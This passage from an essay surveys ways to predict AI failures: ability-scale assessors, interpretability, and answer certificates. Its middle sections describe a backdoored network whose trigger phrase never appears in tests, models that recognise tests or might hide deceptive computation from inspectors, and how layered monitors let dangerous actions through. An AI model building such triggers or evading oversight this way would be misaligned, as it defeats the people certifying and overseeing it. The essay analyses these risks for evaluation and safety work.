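His argument is much better when conditions change. If the company buys a new scanner, last month's sample can't show whether the scanner matters. Someone who knew which features of an image the network uses might work that out before the company pays any wrong bills. Like Durán, Scorzato makes an exception when something other than the network verifies its outputs, as when a laboratory tests the drugs it proposes.

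### Predicting failures from behaviour alone

A theory of failure modes can describe behaviour alone, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise do. Teachers, for example, use what a question demands and what a pupil can do to predict whether the pupil will fail it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built a theory of this kind for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

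An average score doesn't show which problems a system is likely to fail. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. Using that score as a prediction gives the easiest problem and the hardest the same 79.8% chance of being solved, and the score carries over poorly to other mathematics tests.

Their method rates both the task and the model on the same scales:

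1. A language model reads each task and rates what it demands on 18 scales, following written instructions with examples for each level from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it contains.
2. The tester runs the model under study on thousands of rated tasks and records how its success falls as each demand rises. This gives the model an ability level on every scale.
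3. For a new task, the tester compares the demands with the abilities. She can also train a small program, called an assessor, to predict success from the demands.

Zhou and colleagues give a simple example with four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. The comparison also suggests fixes, such as an easier version of the task or a model with more of that ability.

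The scale for the amount of work is included because length can be mistaken for difficulty. A model that gets each addition right 97% of the time gets ten in a row right only 74% of the time, even though none is harder than the others. The scale for unusualness accounts for tasks that a model may have seen in training and can answer from memory.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They compared their assessors with two kinds that don't use the scales. One predicts success from a numerical summary of the question's text, and the other is a language model trained further on past successes and failures. The assessors that used the scales predicted better, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used to fit them. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an overview of the field, reports that a random forest, which averages many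 simple decision trees, beat a specially trained model with eight billion parameters at discrimination on new kinds of task, and was also better calibrated.

That is an advantage over a test record, which applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. An assessor could also reduce the clerk's work. If it picked out 1,000 of the company's 10,000 invoices, and those included 90 of the network's 100 errors, the clerk could handle those 1,000. The network's error rate would be about 0.1% on the remaining 9,000, compared with 1% on all 10,000. The company would still have to check a sample of the remaining invoices to show that the assessor does this well.

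The theory covers only failures caused by a lack of ability, and only abilities that someone has put on the list. Zhou and colleagues chose scales that people can understand, which makes the predictions easy to explain. But an invoice that lists seven items requires no more of any ability than one that lists six. If the network fails on the seven-item invoice, the assessor will still predict success on both.

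A model can also fail at tasks within its ability because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore adds measures of tendency to the ability scales. One runs from diffidence, in which a model may hold back correct answers, to overextension, in which it gives confident and often wrong answers beyond what it knows. The paper tests how well assessors predict success, with and without these measures, on whole data sets left out of their training. This is a stricter test than leaving out random questions, because the questions in one data set tend to resemble each other.

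### Looking for failures inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network's internal numbers do. If they could read a network as an engineer reads a technical drawing, they might be able to list its failure modes before anyone used it.

Studies of the inner workings of networks have produced at least some predictions that later tests confirmed. In 2019 researchers at Google and OpenAI mapped the visual patterns that an image-recognition network used to tell things apart. One pattern that counted towards "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because the ball's red stitching resembles a shark's mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the whale as a shark. A tester who had not looked inside the network would be very unlikely to try this.

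But such a discovery does not give a failure rate. Baseballs almost never appear beside whales, so this failure mode hardly affects the network's performance in use, and finding it does not show how many others exist. An inspection would justify the calculation with corrected invoices only if it showed that failures have no other cause.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating networks, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The paper distinguishes three uses: repairing known faults, detecting bad reasoning behind good answers, and predicting failures nobody has seen. The successes it describes in detail are repairs. In one, a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays first identifies features that doctors have named. When doctors corrected its mistakes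 in identifying these features, its results improved significantly. However, its makers had designed it around those features, so it was never as opaque as an ordinary network.

For ordinary networks, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. These features often seem to match human concepts. Researchers can then strengthen a feature and see what changes. In one project, strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, made a model better at tasks that needed that notation.

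The labels researchers give features don't always hold. One group studied a model's activations in chat conversations and found a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web pages.

Lee and colleagues use an invented translation model to show why this happens. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a number in the network that rises whenever the text mentions a male doctor and makes the network choose the masculine form in Spanish. The number might stand for "doctor", in which case the network is biased, or for "male", in which case it is not. The training text can't settle which, so the researcher has to try sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs.

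The stamp problem therefore also applies to features inside the network. A feature's label is a generalisation from the inputs on which someone has observed the feature, and it can fail on new inputs just as a network's accuracy can. Unlike a test record, however, an inspection gives the researcher a specific claim that she can try to refute with a few well-chosen inputs.

Plain testing has found serious shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. Researchers found that networks could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, which should be impossible for a network that compares them. The researchers did not need to look inside the networks, but someone had to think of hiding a sentence. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability will one day find such shortcuts without anyone having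 to guess them first.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk. A company with a mistaken theory about corrected invoices would be worse off than one with no theory, because it would have stopped checking other invoices.

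### The phrase that no test contains

An August 2026 preprint claims to prove that some failures can't be found without looking inside. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, take a sound system that computes a score s(x) for each input x, and construct a compromised copy that computes

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v

For the invoice network, v could be 1 if the invoice contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't, with W large enough to turn a rejection into an approval. If no test invoice contains the phrase, v is always 0 and the two networks give identical outputs on every test, so their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage are the same. A monitor that uses only the test inputs, the right answers and the network's outputs will flag both networks equally often, even if that means wrongly flagging the sound one 5% of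 the time. Once suppliers start using the phrase, the compromised network will approve their invoices.

The proof is correct within its assumptions, and it makes the point suggested by the stamps more precise. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that it is an existence proof, so it does not show that real networks often contain such phrases. It also assumes that the monitor sees only data from the test conditions, before anything changes. A monitor that checks incoming invoices after release can detect an unfamiliar phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues built one that uses only the inputs, without the correct answers, and found that withholding answers when it raised an alarm cut errors by 28%.

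They also extend the result to features that are very rare in the test rather than absent. The two systems' test results then differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as the feature gets rarer. Moderately rare features are less worrying. If the phrase appears on 1% of invoices, a random test of 3,000 invoices will include about 30 that contain it.

A tester who types the phrase into an invoice will see the compromised network's decision change, without needing the network's file. This gives more reason to doubt a further conclusion by Shakhovska and colleagues, who argue that detecting the compromised network before release requires access to its structure, so nobody can certify a system against this kind of failure when its owner only lets outsiders send it queries. The theorem doesn't cover this tester because she is no longer sampling from the usual supply of invoices.

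Her difficulty is knowing what to type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion three-token phrases, far too many to try. Access to the file could narrow the search but does not guarantee success. In the formula above, anyone can read off W and see that the phrase matters. In a deep network, many numbers may produce the response together, and only when the whole phrase is present. Someone who measured the network's sensitivity to each word on ordinary invoices could then find no sign of the phrase's effect.

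### Can inspection give high reliability?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 for urgent work on interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual reasoning is that a deceptive system can give testers the answers they hope for, but the computation behind those answers is much harder to disguise. Evidence that models recognise tests makes this reasoning more attractive because it weakens the case for relying on behaviour alone.

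Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used to accept this argument and now rejects it. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws but thinks that inspection has flaws just as deep. Current tools recover only part of what a network computes, and researchers cannot easily measure how much they have missed because they have no known correct answer to compare against. Networks also seem to contain many half-learned rules for special cases alongside some clean structure. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers using these tools misread it.

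The central difficulty Nanda raises is proving a negative. Finding a mechanism for deception would tell researchers something important, but if they find none, it may not exist or they may have overlooked it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a network before they could rule it out. Ruling it out amounts to showing that u is 0 in the calculation with corrected invoices, and partial understanding isn't enough to show that.

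Nanda would still use interpretability as one layer among several, because even a weak monitor adds protection if it misses different things from the others. But if one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 20%, 2% get past both even when their misses are independent. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and these two monitors would fall well short of that.

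Researchers could also use inspection to improve the tests. If they can find a model's internal signal for "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. When a model does something strange, researchers may find a possible explanation in its activations, which they can check in other ways.

Nanda is arguing about systems far more capable than people, and he says he is not very confident about where decades of research might lead, particularly if AI systems do most of it. His objection to proving negatives also applies to present systems, but it is weaker when a company needs only moderate reliability or wants to find some failure modes rather than rule out all of them.

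### Checking the answer instead of the system

All these approaches try to establish how reliable the network is. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, by the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala, discusses systems that avoid this question by attaching a certificate to each answer. A certificate is evidence that a simple program can check. Chlipala compares it to a tax return, where taxpayers have to set out the calculation behind the amount they owe. An auditor can check the return against the few rules it uses, even if the accountant searched the whole tax code for savings.

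The strongest certificate is a formal proof, written in a logical language so that a program can verify every step. A model that writes software could also supply a proof that the software meets its specification. If the model has made a mistake, the proof will contain a flaw and the checker will reject it. Coding agents can already do some of this, and one has written an entire verified compiler, which translates code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning.

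With a sound checker, the network's failure rate determines how often the company gets no answer, rather than how many wrong answers get through. If 1% of the network's decisions are wrong and the checker rejects them all, the clerk receives about 100 extra invoices a year, and the company doesn't need a theory of why the network got them wrong.

A rejected answer does little harm with invoices, but Chlipala points out that other systems have no safe default. Software that flies an aircraft through bad weather has to choose something, so having no answer is itself a failure. The system could retry until it produces a valid certificate, which takes two attempts on average if each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success. But if the network makes a systematic error on a case, the loop may never end.

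Many tasks have no certificate. A checker needs a definition of a correct answer that a program can apply, and nobody has written one for "this X-ray shows a tumour" or "this scan says 71 euros". Sometimes the definition exists but a certificate is hard to find, as with a mathematical conjecture that has gone unproved for a century. A language model's written reasoning looks like a certificate, but no program can verify each step of ordinary prose, and Chlipala doesn't think such reasoning supports strong guarantees.

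He would like designers to return to systems of explicit rules, sometimes combined with deep learning. Experts can review every rule in such a system before anyone uses it, and the system can record which rules led to each conclusion. He admits that this approach went out of fashion in the 1980s and that learned systems have since succeeded in many areas where rules did not. Reading a messy scan is one of those areas, so the invoice company could use rules to decide whether to pay but would still need a network to read the bill.

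Even a valid proof covers only what the specification states. In *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers*, Chlipala describes an email server that must show each employee his own messages, in any order. A server could meet this specification and still arrange an employee's messages in an order that reveals something about his boss's inbox. If the designers specify the order, the time the server takes to reply may reveal the same information. The invoice company would have the same problem. Its checker could confirm that every payment matches a purchase order, that the amounts agree and that nobody has paid the bill before, and still accept an invoice for goods that never arrived.
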